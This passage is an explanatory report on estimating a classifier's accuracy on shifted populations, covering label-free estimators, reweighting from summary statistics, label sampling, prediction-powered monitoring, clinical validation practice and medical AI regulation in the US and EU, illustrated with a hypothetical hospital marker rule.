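Their tool, MOVAL, makes these class-by-class corrections and combines several measures of confidence. On real-world classification tasks, it reduced the estimation error by 43% compared with earlier methods. The tests used natural and medical images. The work was aimed mainly at shifts caused by changes in how a scanner or camera records an image. Concept shift would break the class-by-class correction too, because the reliability of a "sick" prediction would no longer carry over to the new population.

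Garg and colleagues proved that no estimator works for every shift, but they also proposed a simple one that often does well, average thresholded confidence (ATC). The developer sets a confidence threshold so that the share of held-out source records below it equals the classifier's error rate. If the classifier is 94% accurate, 6% of the records fall below the threshold. The estimated accuracy on a new population is the share of its records above that threshold. A boosted ensemble has enough distinct scores for this method, but the marker rule has only two levels of confidence, so no threshold leaves 6% of patients below it.

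Developers can also estimate target accuracy from how often models agree, using a pattern in neural networks called agreement on the line. Where accuracy on the line holds, the rate at which two networks agree on target records rises linearly with their agreement rate on source records, with nearly the same slope and intercept as for accuracy. Measuring agreement takes no labels, so a developer can fit the line to the agreement rates of pairs of networks, then use it to estimate each network's target accuracy from its held-out accuracy. For example, if the agreement rates follow the line with slope 0.7 from the section on model rankings, the method predicts 86.2% target accuracy for a network with 94% held-out accuracy. On tabular data, accuracy on the line often fails to hold, and then there is no reason to expect the two lines to match.

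*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) argues that such methods rely entirely on the model under evaluation, whose predictions become biased under the shift. It proposes also using a foundation model that performs well on many kinds of data. This helps only if the foundation model provides information about the new population that the evaluated model does not.

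### How the label-free methods did in ODP-Bench

*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares ten label-free methods on 1,444 trained models and 29 shifted datasets, of which 27 contain images, two contain text and none contains tabular data. For each dataset, it computes the rank correlation between each method's scores and the models' true accuracies, and counts a method as effective if the correlation exceeds 0.7. The table gives the results for three of the methods on eight of the datasets.

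| Target data | What differs from training | ATC | Difference of confidences | Agreement | Effective methods, of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | artificial noise, blur and similar | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.99 | 9 |
| NICO++ | background of the photograph | 0.97 | 0.74 | 0.93 | 9 |
| CIFAR-10.1 | newly collected images | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.85 | 4 |
| FMoW, satellite images | year and region | 0.96 | 0.17 | 0.86 | 4 |
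| iWildCam, wildlife photographs | camera location | 0.67 | 0.34 | 0.51 | 0 |
| Camelyon17, tumour images | hospital | 0.30 | −0.51 | −0.64 | 2 |
| CelebA, faces | only blond men | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0 |
| CheXpert, chest X-rays | only women who are ill | 0.05 | −0.75 | −0.53 | 1 |

The methods do best on artificial corruptions, which earlier studies had mostly used to test them. They also do well on NICO++, where the shift is mainly covariate shift.

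The worst results are on groups where a shortcut misleads the models. CelebA models learn to recognise blond hair from photographs in which most blond people are women. They then classify blond men as not blond with high confidence, so a method that relies on their confidence does not detect these errors. To check whether the methods simply struggle with small parts of a dataset, Yu and colleagues repeated the test on each object category of PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, where no strong shortcut defines the groups. The average correlation for five of the methods stayed between 0.64 and 0.79, so the shortcuts seem to be the cause of the worst results.

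A rank correlation shows whether a method puts models in the right order, but a hospital with one classifier needs an estimate of that classifier's accuracy. A method that overestimated every model's accuracy by ten points would still have a rank correlation of 1. The ten methods also do not include ranking the models by held-out accuracy, which takes no extra work and is nearly perfect where accuracy on the line holds. In its simplest form, the agreement method applies the same increasing linear function to every model's held-out accuracy, so it ranks the models exactly as held-out accuracy does.

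We have no results for these methods on tabular data, so we can only guess how well they would do. They may do poorly, because concept shift causes most large drops in accuracy on tabular data. A tree ensemble's confidence also does not fall for patients outside the range of the training data, like the 90-year-old in the section on ensembles.

### When a hospital can share only summary statistics

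Privacy rules often stop hospitals from sharing patient records, but many publish tables of averages. *Extensive benchmarking of a method that estimates external model performance* (El-Hay, Reps and Yanover, 2025) cites limited access to outside patient data as the reason for estimating a model's performance from such tables.

*Estimating Model Performance on External Samples from Their Limited Statistical Characteristics* (El-Hay and Yanover, 2022) describes the method. The outside hospital supplies the prevalence of the outcome and the average of each feature, separately for patients with and without the outcome. The developer looks for weights on the source records that reproduce these averages. Many sets of weights usually do, so the developer uses the set closest to equal weights, then computes accuracy, AUROC or another measure on the weighted records.

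This method correctly estimates accuracy at the heart hospital. Suppose the hospital reports that 14% of its patients have the disease, and that 71% of the sick and 11.6% of the healthy have a high marker. To match these figures, healthy source patients with a high marker need a weight of 5, sick patients with a high marker need 0.56, and everyone else needs 1. The weighted accuracy is 86%. The method can detect concept shift here because the hospital's averages are split by outcome and so contain information about the labels. If the hospital published only overall averages, the estimate would go back to 94%.

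Real tables have more columns, and the averages don't capture the correlations between columns within each outcome group. El-Hay and Yanover simulated this with ten features and 5,000 records. The model's AUROC was about 0.84 on the original population and 0.73 on the new one. The average error of the estimate was 0.011 when the correlations between features barely changed and 0.043 when they changed a lot. Even the larger error was well under half of the drop in AUROC that a developer would have missed by relying on the original figure. They also tested boosted trees that predicted surgery or death among patients with ulcerative colitis, and the estimates were close to the true AUROCs when the model was moved between age groups.

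El-Hay, Reps and Yanover (2023) tested the method on five US health databases in *Estimating model performance on external data sources from their summary statistics*. They predicted five outcomes, such as fracture and seizure, among people taking medication for depression. Their larger regression models used age, sex and 84 items of medical history. For most of these models, the estimated AUROC was closer to the true external AUROC than the internal AUROC was. For models that used only age and sex, the estimate was sometimes worse than assuming the AUROC would not change, probably because two columns aren't enough to tell how different the populations are.

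The method also needs the source to contain every kind of patient found in the target. In one database, 97% of patients were 65 or over, and in another, under 1% were. The software checks for this problem and gives no estimate when it finds it, which accounts for some missing results.

Estimates of the Brier score, the average squared difference between predicted risk and outcome, were very accurate for both kinds of model. This may be less impressive than it sounds, because seizures affected between 0.4% and 1% of patients, and for such a rare outcome the Brier score depends almost entirely on the prevalence, which the outside database supplies. El-Hay and colleagues recommend using the method to compare candidate models and discard poor ones early, but they expect that a real external validation will usually still be necessary.

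### What a few hundred labels can do

Labelled target records need no assumption about the type of shift. If the heart hospital confirms the diagnoses of 200 randomly chosen patients and the marker rule is right for 172 of them, its estimated accuracy is 86%, with a 95% interval of

$$0.86 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.86 \times 0.14}{200}} \approx 0.86 \pm 0.048.$$

The interval runs from 81.2% to 90.8%, which excludes 94%. Smaller drops take more labels to detect. An 80% chance of distinguishing the referral centre's 92% from 94% would require about 1,200.

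Accuracy is also the easiest measure to estimate precisely. Sensitivity depends only on the sick patients, and only about 28 of the 200 would be sick. If the rule caught 20 of them, its sensitivity would be 71%, give or take 17 points. A common rule of thumb for validating a clinical model is to include at least 100 patients with the outcome and 100 without it, which takes about 700 patients at a prevalence of 14%.

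The 200 patients have to be a random sample, or the hospital has to know how it chose them. Doctors tend to confirm diagnoses more often in patients who look ill. If half of the labelled patients had a high marker, the rule would be right for only 72.5% of them. Weighting the two groups by their true shares, 20% and 80%, brings the estimate back to 86%.

Labels can also improve the classifier. Liu and colleagues tested five kinds of model, including random forests and boosted trees, and found that 250 Puerto Rican records helped more if they came from the group whose outcomes had changed most. In a separate test, they used target records only to choose among models already trained on Californians. This substantially improved the chosen tree ensembles and the methods that train for worst-case populations. Choosing with Californian data in three different ways made little difference.

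A hospital can't use the same labels to improve a classifier and to measure its accuracy, just as a developer can't test on training data. Records from the most affected group also can't be used to estimate overall accuracy unless the hospital has labels from other patients too and reweights the records. A hospital that can label 500 records might therefore choose 250 for training from the group whose outcomes have changed most, and draw the other 250 at random from all patients for testing.

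### Combining a few labels with many predictions

A hospital with 200 confirmed diagnoses usually has thousands of patients without one. Another model may be able to guess the missing diagnoses, for example by reading doctors' notes. The guesses will contain errors, but the confirmed cases show how large the resulting bias is. This is the idea of prediction-powered inference. With $n$ labelled and $N$ unlabelled records, the estimated error rate is

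$$\hat{R} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{unlabelled}} \tilde{\ell} \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{labelled}} (\ell - \tilde{\ell}),$$

where $\ell$ is 1 if the classifier contradicts the true outcome and 0 otherwise, and $\tilde{\ell}$ is the same for the guessed outcome.

Suppose the marker rule contradicts the guessed diagnosis for 10% of 2,000 unlabelled patients at the heart hospital. Among the 200 labelled patients, the rule is wrong for 29 but contradicts the guess for only 22. The guesses therefore understate the error rate by 3.5 points, and the corrected estimate is 13.5%. If scoring the rule against the guesses gives the wrong result for nine of the 200 patients, the 95% interval is about ±3.2 points, compared with ±4.9 from the labels alone. An interval that narrow would take about 470 labelled patients without the guesses. Poor guesses do not bias the estimate, but they can make it less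 precise, so the full method multiplies $\tilde{\ell}$ by a factor that reduces the guesses' influence when they are uninformative.

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* applies this estimate to a classifier in continuous use. Repeated checks increase the chance of a false alarm, so the method uses a lower bound on the average loss since monitoring began that holds, with a chosen probability, at every time step at once. It raises an alarm when this bound exceeds an upper bound on the source loss plus a tolerance. The chance of ever raising an alarm while the average loss stays within the tolerance is below a limit set in advance, whatever the type of shift and however inaccurate the guesses. The labelled records must still be a random sample of current cases.

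In one experiment, the images given to a classifier became gradually noisier. Each step had one labelled image and 15 unlabelled ones, for which a larger network guessed the labels. The true average loss passed the limit at step 600. The combined method raised its alarm at about step 760 and a monitor using only the labels at about step 800, while a monitor without labels had raised none by the end. In a second experiment, a language model answered questions that became harder. The loss passed the limit at step 280, and the alarms came at about step 500 for the combined method and 530 for labels alone. The combined method's alarm came earlier when the guesses were better, at step 509 with the weakest of five guessing models and step 450 with the strongest.

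The gain over labels alone is modest, and most of the experiments allowed a 25% chance of ever raising a false alarm, which many hospitals would find too high. The experiments covered images, language-model answers and a telecommunications task, but no tabular data. The running average also reacts slowly to a sudden change. For example, if the marker rule's error rate were 6% for a year and then jumped to 14%, the average since the start would pass the 8% limit set by a 2-point tolerance only in the 18th week after the jump, even if the hospital knew every outcome immediately.

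### Late labels, and outcomes that the prediction changes

Many outcomes take time to appear. Leest and colleagues mention fraud, which may come to light only after an investigation or a disputed payment, and loan defaults, which appear months after the lending decision. If a classifier predicts whether a borrower will default within a year, the newest complete labels describe people who borrowed a year ago. An accuracy estimate based on those labels can be exact for those borrowers and still miss a shift that happened last month.

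Estimating accuracy from only the labels that have already arrived is misleading. Suppose 10% of borrowers default within the year, at an even rate. Three months after lending, only 2.5% have defaulted, and counting the rest as repaid would make correct predictions of later defaults look like false alarms. Scoring only the borrowers who have already defaulted would be just as wrong, because they are all positive cases. A group of cases can be scored safely only after the full follow-up period has passed for all of them. Until then, label-free estimates can serve as a provisional guide.

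Acting on a prediction can also change the outcome. Suppose the marker rule predicts disease a year ahead, and doctors give every high-marker patient a treatment that prevents half of the cases. Of 1,000 patients in the source hospital, 200 have a high marker. Without treatment, 180 of those 200 would fall ill, but with it only 90 do. The rule's measured accuracy falls from 94% to 85%, although it identifies patients at risk as well as before. In the records, the risk for high-marker patients drops from 90% to 45%, which looks like concept shift. A rule retrained on these records would predict that high-marker patients stay healthy, and doctors who followed it would stop treating the people who benefit most.

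Lending has a related problem. A bank never sees whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid, so its labelled records cover only the people the classifier approved.

More labels of the same kind do not solve either problem, since the predictions have influenced all of them. The hospital could run the classifier silently before anyone acts on it, as the Boston hospitals did with Epic's sepsis model, but that measures accuracy only at the start. To keep measuring it, the hospital could withhold the predictions for a small random group of patients and score the classifier on that group alone. Similarly, a bank could approve a small random share of the applicants whom its classifier would reject. These options leave some patients untreated and some loans unpaid, and in medicine withholding a useful warning may be unethical. Recording who received the treatment does not require withholding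 predictions, but it allows a correction only if the hospital also knows how well the treatment works.

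## How to evaluate a classifier meant for a new population

Developers usually have to choose a model before they have any labelled records from the target population. The best they can do is split their existing records so that the test cases differ from the training cases in the way future cases will. A classifier for next year's patients at the same hospital therefore needs a different split from a classifier for patients at another hospital.

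### Random splits and resampling

A random split imitates neither situation, and it also invites abuse. Collins and colleagues warn that researchers who dislike the result can split the data again until they get a better one. For small datasets they recommend bootstrapping, which uses every record for both fitting and testing:

1. Fit the model on all the records and score it on the same records.
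2. Draw a resample of the same size, with replacement, and repeat the whole model-building process on it.
3. Score this second model on its own resample and on the original records. The difference estimates how much a model flatters itself on its training data.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 about 500 times and subtract the average difference from the score in step 1.

In their trauma example, which used a regression model, this correction came closer to the true performance than a random split did. It works less well for random forests, because about 63% of the original records also appear in each resample. Suppose a forest classifies every training record correctly and 80% of new ones. A forest trained on a resample then scores 100% on that resample and about 93% on the original records, so the corrected score is 93%, far above the true 80%. Out-of-bag error or cross-validation avoids this problem.

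### Splits by time

A time-based split trains on records from before some date and tests on later ones. For the split to imitate deployment fairly, the training set should include only outcomes the developer would have known by that date.

In *TabReD*, Rubachev, Kartashev and colleagues (2025) looked for time-based splits in 100 datasets used to compare methods for tabular data. Of those without other faults, 53 had records collected over time, but only 15 included the dates needed to split them. Another 11 of the 100 leaked information about the answers. The researchers therefore assembled eight new datasets with dates, from data science competitions and a large technology company, and ran several methods on both a time-based and a random split of each. The table gives each method's average improvement over a plain neural network.

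| Method | Random split | Time-based split |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | +2.02% | +0.91% |
| Ensemble of networks with number embeddings | +0.96% | +1.28% |
| TabR, a network that looks up similar training records | +0.60% | −2.78% |
| Single network with number embeddings | +0.47% | +0.61% |
| Ensemble of plain networks | +0.28% | +0.67% |
| Plain network with extra training on altered records | −0.47% | −1.98% |

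A number embedding turns each numerical value into a list of values before the network processes it. XGBoost drops from first to second and loses more than half of its lead over the plain network. TabR drops from third to last, mostly because of one weather dataset. Rubachev and colleagues suggest that looking up training records helps less when those records are out of date. Tabular foundation models might share this weakness, but the comparison did not include them.

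Boosted trees still did well on the time-based splits. Across the eight datasets, XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost had average ranks between 2.9 and 3.4, where lower is better, compared with 2.4 for the best ensemble of networks and 7.8 for random forests. Five of the eight tasks involve predicting a number instead of a class, and none is medical.

Collins and colleagues advise against time-based splits when developing a clinical model. If the older records are used for training, the model may not reflect current patients or treatments. If the newer ones are used, the test measures only how the model would have done in the past. They prefer to train on all the records. One option is temporal recalibration, which uses all the years to estimate the effects of the features and the most recent years to estimate the baseline risk.

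Rubachev and colleagues want to know which method to choose, while Collins and colleagues want the best final model from a dataset that is often small, so their positions conflict less than they seem to. A developer with plenty of data can choose the method on a time-based split and then refit it on all the records, though the final model will then have no test score of its own.

### Splits by site

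If the records come from several hospitals, the developer can leave out one hospital at a time, fit the model on the others and test it on the one left out. The final model is still fit on all the data. Collins and colleagues call this internal-external cross-validation. They cite a model, built on 74,944 patients from across the UK, that predicts whether adults with COVID-19 will deteriorate. When its developers left out one region at a time, the AUROC stayed between 0.75 and 0.77.

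Suppose the developer of the marker rule has equally many records from the source hospital, the referral centre, the outbreak hospital and the heart hospital. Training on any three of them produces the same rule, which scores 94%, 92%, 88.1% and 86% on each left-out hospital in turn, an average of 90%. A random split of the pooled records would also give about 90%, but it would not show that the rule scores 86% at one of the hospitals.

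If accuracies across hospitals follow a bell curve, these four results give a 95% prediction interval of about 77% to 100% for a fifth hospital. That is too wide to be much help, but four hospitals don't justify a narrower one. The interval also assumes that the fifth hospital resembles the others as much as they resemble each other.

With more columns, a random split of pooled records can overestimate accuracy at a new hospital as well as being uninformative. A flexible model may learn to recognise each hospital, for example by the tests it orders, and apply that hospital's pattern. This helps on a random test set, because the training data include the same hospitals, but it doesn't help at a new one.

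### External validation, step by step

Once the model is final, it can go through external validation. Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, divide the work into five steps: find a suitable dataset, apply the model to it unchanged, measure its performance, assess its clinical usefulness, and report the results.

The dataset has to represent the people for whom doctors will use the model. UK Biobank, a popular research collection, covers only people who joined between the ages of 40 and 69, so testing on it doesn't measure how well a model works for anyone younger or older. The features must also be available when the model makes its prediction, so a model meant for use before surgery can't rely on a measurement taken in the operating theatre.

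The dataset must be large enough as well. Even 100 cases, the usual minimum, give only a rough idea of calibration. One basic check divides the number of observed cases by the number the model predicted, so that a ratio of 1 is ideal. With $O$ observed cases and a prevalence of $p$, the 95% interval multiplies and divides the ratio by about

$$\exp\left(1.96\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{O}}\right).$$

With 100 cases at the heart hospital, the factor is 1.20, so a model with perfect average calibration could easily seem to predict 20% too many cases. The marker rule predicts 220 cases per 1,000 patients there, but 140 occur. That ratio of 0.64 is far enough from 1 to detect with 100 cases.

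Riley and colleagues use a model that predicts death within 30 days of a heart attack to show why one number is not enough to evaluate a classifier. Its developers fitted it to 2,188 patients in the western United States, and the test used 38,642 other patients from the same trial. The AUROC was 0.81 and the ratio of observed to predicted deaths was 1.01, which looks excellent. But the calibration slope, which measures how the true log-odds change as the predicted log-odds change, was 0.72 when it should be 1. At that slope, if the model gives one patient odds of death 7.4 times another's, the true odds differ by a factor of about 4.2. The model's predicted risks were too extreme, and those above 20% were clearly too high.

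A common kind of calibration plot would have hidden the problem. It sorts patients into ten equal groups by predicted risk and plots one point for each. Nine of the ten points were below a risk of 20%, where the model did well. Riley and colleagues therefore recommend a smooth curve over the whole range of predicted risk.

The error at high risks may not matter much, since doctors would treat a patient at 40% and one at 60% alike. Net benefit measures this directly. If doctors treat anyone with a risk of at least $t$, then

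$$\text{net benefit} = \frac{\text{true positives}}{n} - \frac{\text{false positives}}{n} \times \frac{t}{1-t}.$$

At a threshold of 10%, each false alarm cancels a ninth of the benefit of a detected case. Treating nobody has a net benefit of 0. The table shows the marker rule's net benefit per 1,000 patients in each of the four hospitals.

| | Source hospital | Referral centre | Outbreak hospital | Heart hospital |
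|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 94% | 92% | 88.1% | 86% |
| Net benefit of the rule, 10% threshold | 178 | 533 | 490 | 89 |
| Net benefit of treating everyone, 10% threshold | 133 | 511 | 556 | 44 |
| Net benefit of the rule, 50% threshold | 160 | 480 | 481 | 0 |
| Net benefit of treating everyone, 50% threshold | −560 | 120 | 200 | −720 |

At the 10% threshold, the rule is still worth using at the heart hospital, where its accuracy is lowest. At the outbreak hospital it is worse than treating everyone, because low-marker patients there have a 22% risk and go untreated under the rule. At the 50% threshold, however, the rule is useless only at the heart hospital. A doctor could not have learned this from accuracy or AUROC. Riley and colleagues recommend choosing the thresholds beforehand, with clinicians and patients.

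The last thing to measure is how much performance varies between sites. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* describes a model that predicts death from COVID-19, tested on 24 groups of patients in 16 countries. Its pooled AUROC was 0.77, with a 95% prediction interval for a new group of 0.63 to 0.87. For the ratio of observed to predicted deaths, the interval was 0.23 to 1.89. A new hospital could expect the model to rank its patients fairly well, but could not tell whether it would predict about four times the true number of deaths or about half.

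### Why no validation is final

*There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* argues that a validation describes one place at one time, for three reasons.

Patients differ between hospitals, even hospitals of the same kind. In a study of ovarian tumours at 17 centres in seven countries, 26% of patients at specialist cancer centres had a malignant tumour, compared with 10% at the other centres.

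Measurements differ too. In the ovarian study's field, one analysis covered 2,407 patients who were asked whether they used hormonal therapy. About 20% of the variation in their answers came from which clinician asked, partly because clinicians disagreed on what counted. Measuring more carefully at the new site does not necessarily help, because the model learned from less careful measurements.

Populations and care also change over time. At the start of the 2000s, EuroSCORE, a model of death after heart surgery, predicted an average risk of 5.6% for British and Irish patients, and 4.1% died. By 2011 it predicted 7.6%, and 2.8% died. Its AUROC showed no steady decline over the decade, so monitoring AUROC alone would not have revealed the growing overestimate.

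Even a model that has performed well in dozens of places may therefore perform poorly in the next one. The article still calls such results "an important and reassuring finding", and recommends that hospitals validate a model locally before using it, then monitor and update it.

### Recurring local validation

*All models are local* (Youssef, Pencina and colleagues, 2023) proposes replacing external validation with recurring local validation. Before launch, each hospital would test the model on its own past records, then run it silently and adjust it if necessary. After launch, the hospital would repeat the tests regularly. Software companies already manage their own models this way.

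Their argument is strongest for models that use operational data, such as the timing of orders. They point out that hospitals in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai treat patients and keep records so differently that a model predicting readmission equally well in all three would need an explanation.

Some hospitals have no suitable records and should start with a silent pilot. They could instead rely on evidence from similar places, but Youssef and colleagues argue that nobody has a validated measure of how similar two populations are, and that two hospitals with similar patients can have very different equipment and routines.

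That reply doesn't solve the problem of size. *Beyond One-Time Validation* (2024), which proposes a similar scheme, acknowledges that repeated validation may need more resources than a one-off test. In a small hospital, the scarcest resource may be cases. If it admits 250 patients a month and 3% develop sepsis, it needs about 13 months to collect 100 cases, and by then the early ones may no longer be representative. Adjusting the model sooner can do harm. With 20 cases, an estimate of how far to shift the predicted log-odds has a margin of about ±0.44, so the corrected odds could be off by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. If the true drift is smaller than that, the correction may well add more error than it removes.

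A small hospital therefore needs evidence from elsewhere more than a large one does. External tests at many sites show whether a model ranks patients well in general and how much its calibration varies, so a hospital can use them to reject a poor model before paying for it. The Michigan study of Epic's first sepsis model was in effect a local validation, but other hospitals could learn from it because the researchers published it. For this reason, Youssef and colleagues' suggestion that external validation "may not even be necessary" seems too strong. Hospitals could sensibly use broad external evidence to choose a model and local data to check what varies most, usually calibration. Hospitals in a network could also pool their cases after checking that their results are similar enough.

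### What a report should disclose

This evaluation is possible only if published studies report where their data came from. Under TRIPOD+AI, a 2024 checklist for studies that develop or test prediction models, authors should report the setting, location and dates of their data and the criteria for including patients. They should also identify differences between the development and evaluation data in setting, eligibility, outcome and predictors. Readers can use this information to judge which kind of shift a test involved.

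A study can follow a reporting checklist perfectly and still have poor methods. *Application of artificial intelligence in the diagnosis and treatment of thyroid cancer* notes that reporting standards promote transparency but do not establish the quality of a study's methods.

Judging quality is the purpose of PROBAST, a tool for assessing the risk of bias, and its 2025 update PROBAST+AI. Riley and colleagues list the original tool's questions about data, which include:

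- Were all inclusions and exclusions of participants appropriate?
- Are all predictors available when the model is meant to be used?
- Was the outcome defined and determined in a similar way for everyone?
- Was the time between measuring the predictors and determining the outcome appropriate?

Reviewers using PROBAST+AI also rate applicability, meaning how well a study's participants, predictors and outcome match the use they have in mind. A well-run test of a classifier in a cancer centre, for example, can have a low risk of bias but poor applicability to a family doctor's patients.

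### Rules in the United States and the European Union

Manufacturers generally lock medical AI software once a regulator has authorised it, and a later change can require a new assessment. *AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026) describes how the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has loosened this requirement. Under guidance from August 2025, a manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan, which lists the changes it intends to make and the criteria each must meet. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without another submission. For a sepsis model, a plan might allow yearly retraining on new records, provided sensitivity stays above a stated level. The guidance is not legally binding.

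In January 2025, the FDA issued a separate draft document that covers the whole life of an AI device. According to *ClinGuard* (2026), it sets expectations for managing changes to models and data, monitoring performance and checking for bias across subgroups.

The FDA's public database of adverse events is a poor substitute for such monitoring. Afdideh and colleagues cite an analysis of 943 reports on 823 AI devices from 2010 to 2023, in which the system was judged insufficient for assessing the devices' safety and effectiveness. Hospitals report events such as injuries, not gradual losses of accuracy.

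In the European Union, the Medical Devices Regulation requires manufacturers to monitor their products after sale. The AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, which include many clinical ones. Its Article 10 comes closest to naming distribution shift, because it requires training and test data to take account of the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting of intended use, as far as the purpose requires. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy throughout the system's life and a statement of that level in the instructions. A hospital would learn little from a single accuracy figure unless the manufacturer also described the population on which it was measured. Article 72 requires a post-market monitoring system.

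The act as adopted in 2024 applies these duties to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing this to 2 August 2028 at the latest. The act also lets manufacturers make changes without a new conformity assessment if they documented those changes in advance. But Afdideh and colleagues report that the EU has no equivalent of the FDA's plans and that it remains unclear which changes are substantial enough to need reassessment.

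Monitoring also depends on knowing which products contain AI. The Greek news site Newsbeast reports on a 2026 study of 1,546 software entries in the EU's medical device database. The researchers found 386 products with AI functions, but could identify only 28 of them from the database itself.

### AEGIS, a set of rules for updates

Regulators don't specify which metrics should trigger an update or what counts as acceptable. Afdideh and colleagues built AEGIS to fill that gap. Each time new data arrive, the system retrains the model and tests the new version on a fixed benchmark. It then approves the new version, approves it conditionally, sends it for clinical review or rejects it. The system also has a separate alarm for the version already in use.

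One test used a random forest that detects sepsis in intensive care patients. Its first version caught 72% of the cases in a benchmark of 4,067 patients. The drift score runs from 0 to 1 and is based on a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test of each column.

| Update | New data | Drift score | Sensitivity | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | more patients from the same hospital | 0.00 | 74–75% | approval |
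| 6 | patients from another hospital | 0.41 | 81% | conditional approval |
| 7 | clean batch, but a contaminated training set | 0.00 | 70% | clinical review |
| 8 | 100 patients with extreme values | 1.00 | 70% | approval, with alarm |
| 9 | clean batch | 0.03 | 82% | approval |
| 10 | 25,000 records with corrupted labels and features | 1.00 | 43% | rejection, with alarm |

The researchers designed updates 6 to 10 to trigger particular decisions, so the table shows that the rules work as written, but not how well they would catch an unplanned problem. At the last update, the model's AUROC had only fallen from 0.92 to 0.91, but it now missed more than half of the patients with sepsis.

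A better test used real differences between two hospitals. With batches of 100 patients, the drift score was always higher for the other hospital's patients than for the original hospital's, but it never reached the threshold for action. It reached the threshold in 11% of batches of 200 patients and in all batches of 500, with no false alarms. A small hospital would need a lower threshold or a long time to collect enough patients.

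AEGIS's drift score covers only features, so it would not detect the shift at the heart hospital. The sepsis model uses features that summarise a patient's whole stay, including its length, which is among the most important. These features aren't available when a real prediction is made, so the model would fail PROBAST's question about predictors.

The fixed benchmark is also a problem because the population it represents may stop being the one the model serves. In a second trial, AEGIS controlled updates to a network that outlines brain tumours on scans, scored from 0 to 1 by overlap with experts' outlines. From the eighth update on, it rejected all five new versions because the benchmark score had fallen from 0.74 to between about 0.70 and 0.72. For four of these versions, the researchers also recorded scores on newly arrived scans, and all were 0.90 or higher, above any before the seventh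 update. The newer scans may have been easier. But a rule that forbids any loss on old cases can block a model that has improved on current ones, so someone has to decide which cases matter more.

### How practice compares

Most published clinical models never get a second test. In *External validation, impact assessment and clinical utilization of clinical prediction models*, Arshi, Cowley and colleagues (2025) followed a random sample of 109 articles, published between 1995 and 2020, that introduced regression models. Eighteen of the articles (17%) later had a published external validation of their model, and one had a study of the effect of using its model.

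Clinicians have used some models despite a lack of validation. In a survey that drew replies for 34 of the articles, half of the respondents said that clinicians had used their model. Only four of those 17 models had an external validation after publication, and none had a study of its effect. Authors whose models were in use may have been more likely to reply, so the true share in use is probably lower, but this bias less easily explains the shortage of evidence for the models that were used.

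Authorised devices do not have much more public evidence behind them. For *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (2026), Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues searched for trials of every AI device the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025.

| Evidence found | Devices | Share of 1,357 |
|---|---|---|
| Linked to a registered trial | 34 | 2.5% |
| Results posted in the trial registry | 12 | 0.9% |
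| Peer-reviewed publication | 12 | 0.9% |
| Tested on outcomes such as death or readmission | 3 | 0.2% |

The article calls the 34 trials prospective, but its breakdown lists four as retrospective, so 30 is the safer count. Only nine of the 34 reported results for any subgroup, such as women or older patients, and a hospital with an unusual mix of patients needs those results most.

The researchers found the trials through links in the FDA's device summaries, so they would have missed any that weren't linked there. Manufacturers may also have submitted unpublished tests to the FDA. 78% of the devices are for radiology, so the figures are weaker evidence about classifiers for tabular data. Still, the most common route to the US market requires a manufacturer to show only that a device is substantially equivalent to an existing one. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a review of reviews,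 therefore advises buyers not to treat market authorisation as sufficient evidence that a model will transfer to their setting.

Monitoring after launch also seems to be rare. Yesil (2026), in *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight*, summarises a review of 12 studies of clinical AI in use. Nearly all the projects involved doctors in development and testing, but none reported a formal way for clinicians to keep overseeing the system afterwards. Yesil concludes that such monitoring was "entirely absent", which goes beyond the evidence, because a study may not have described monitoring that took place. The 12 studies also cover only a small sample of the hospitals that use such systems.

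A formal role is not enough for clinicians who cannot act on what they see. Duke Health's *Comment* summarises a proposal that they need knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge them and the practical ability to intervene. A doctor at the heart hospital who noticed that half of the marker rule's alarms were false would need all four to get the rule changed.
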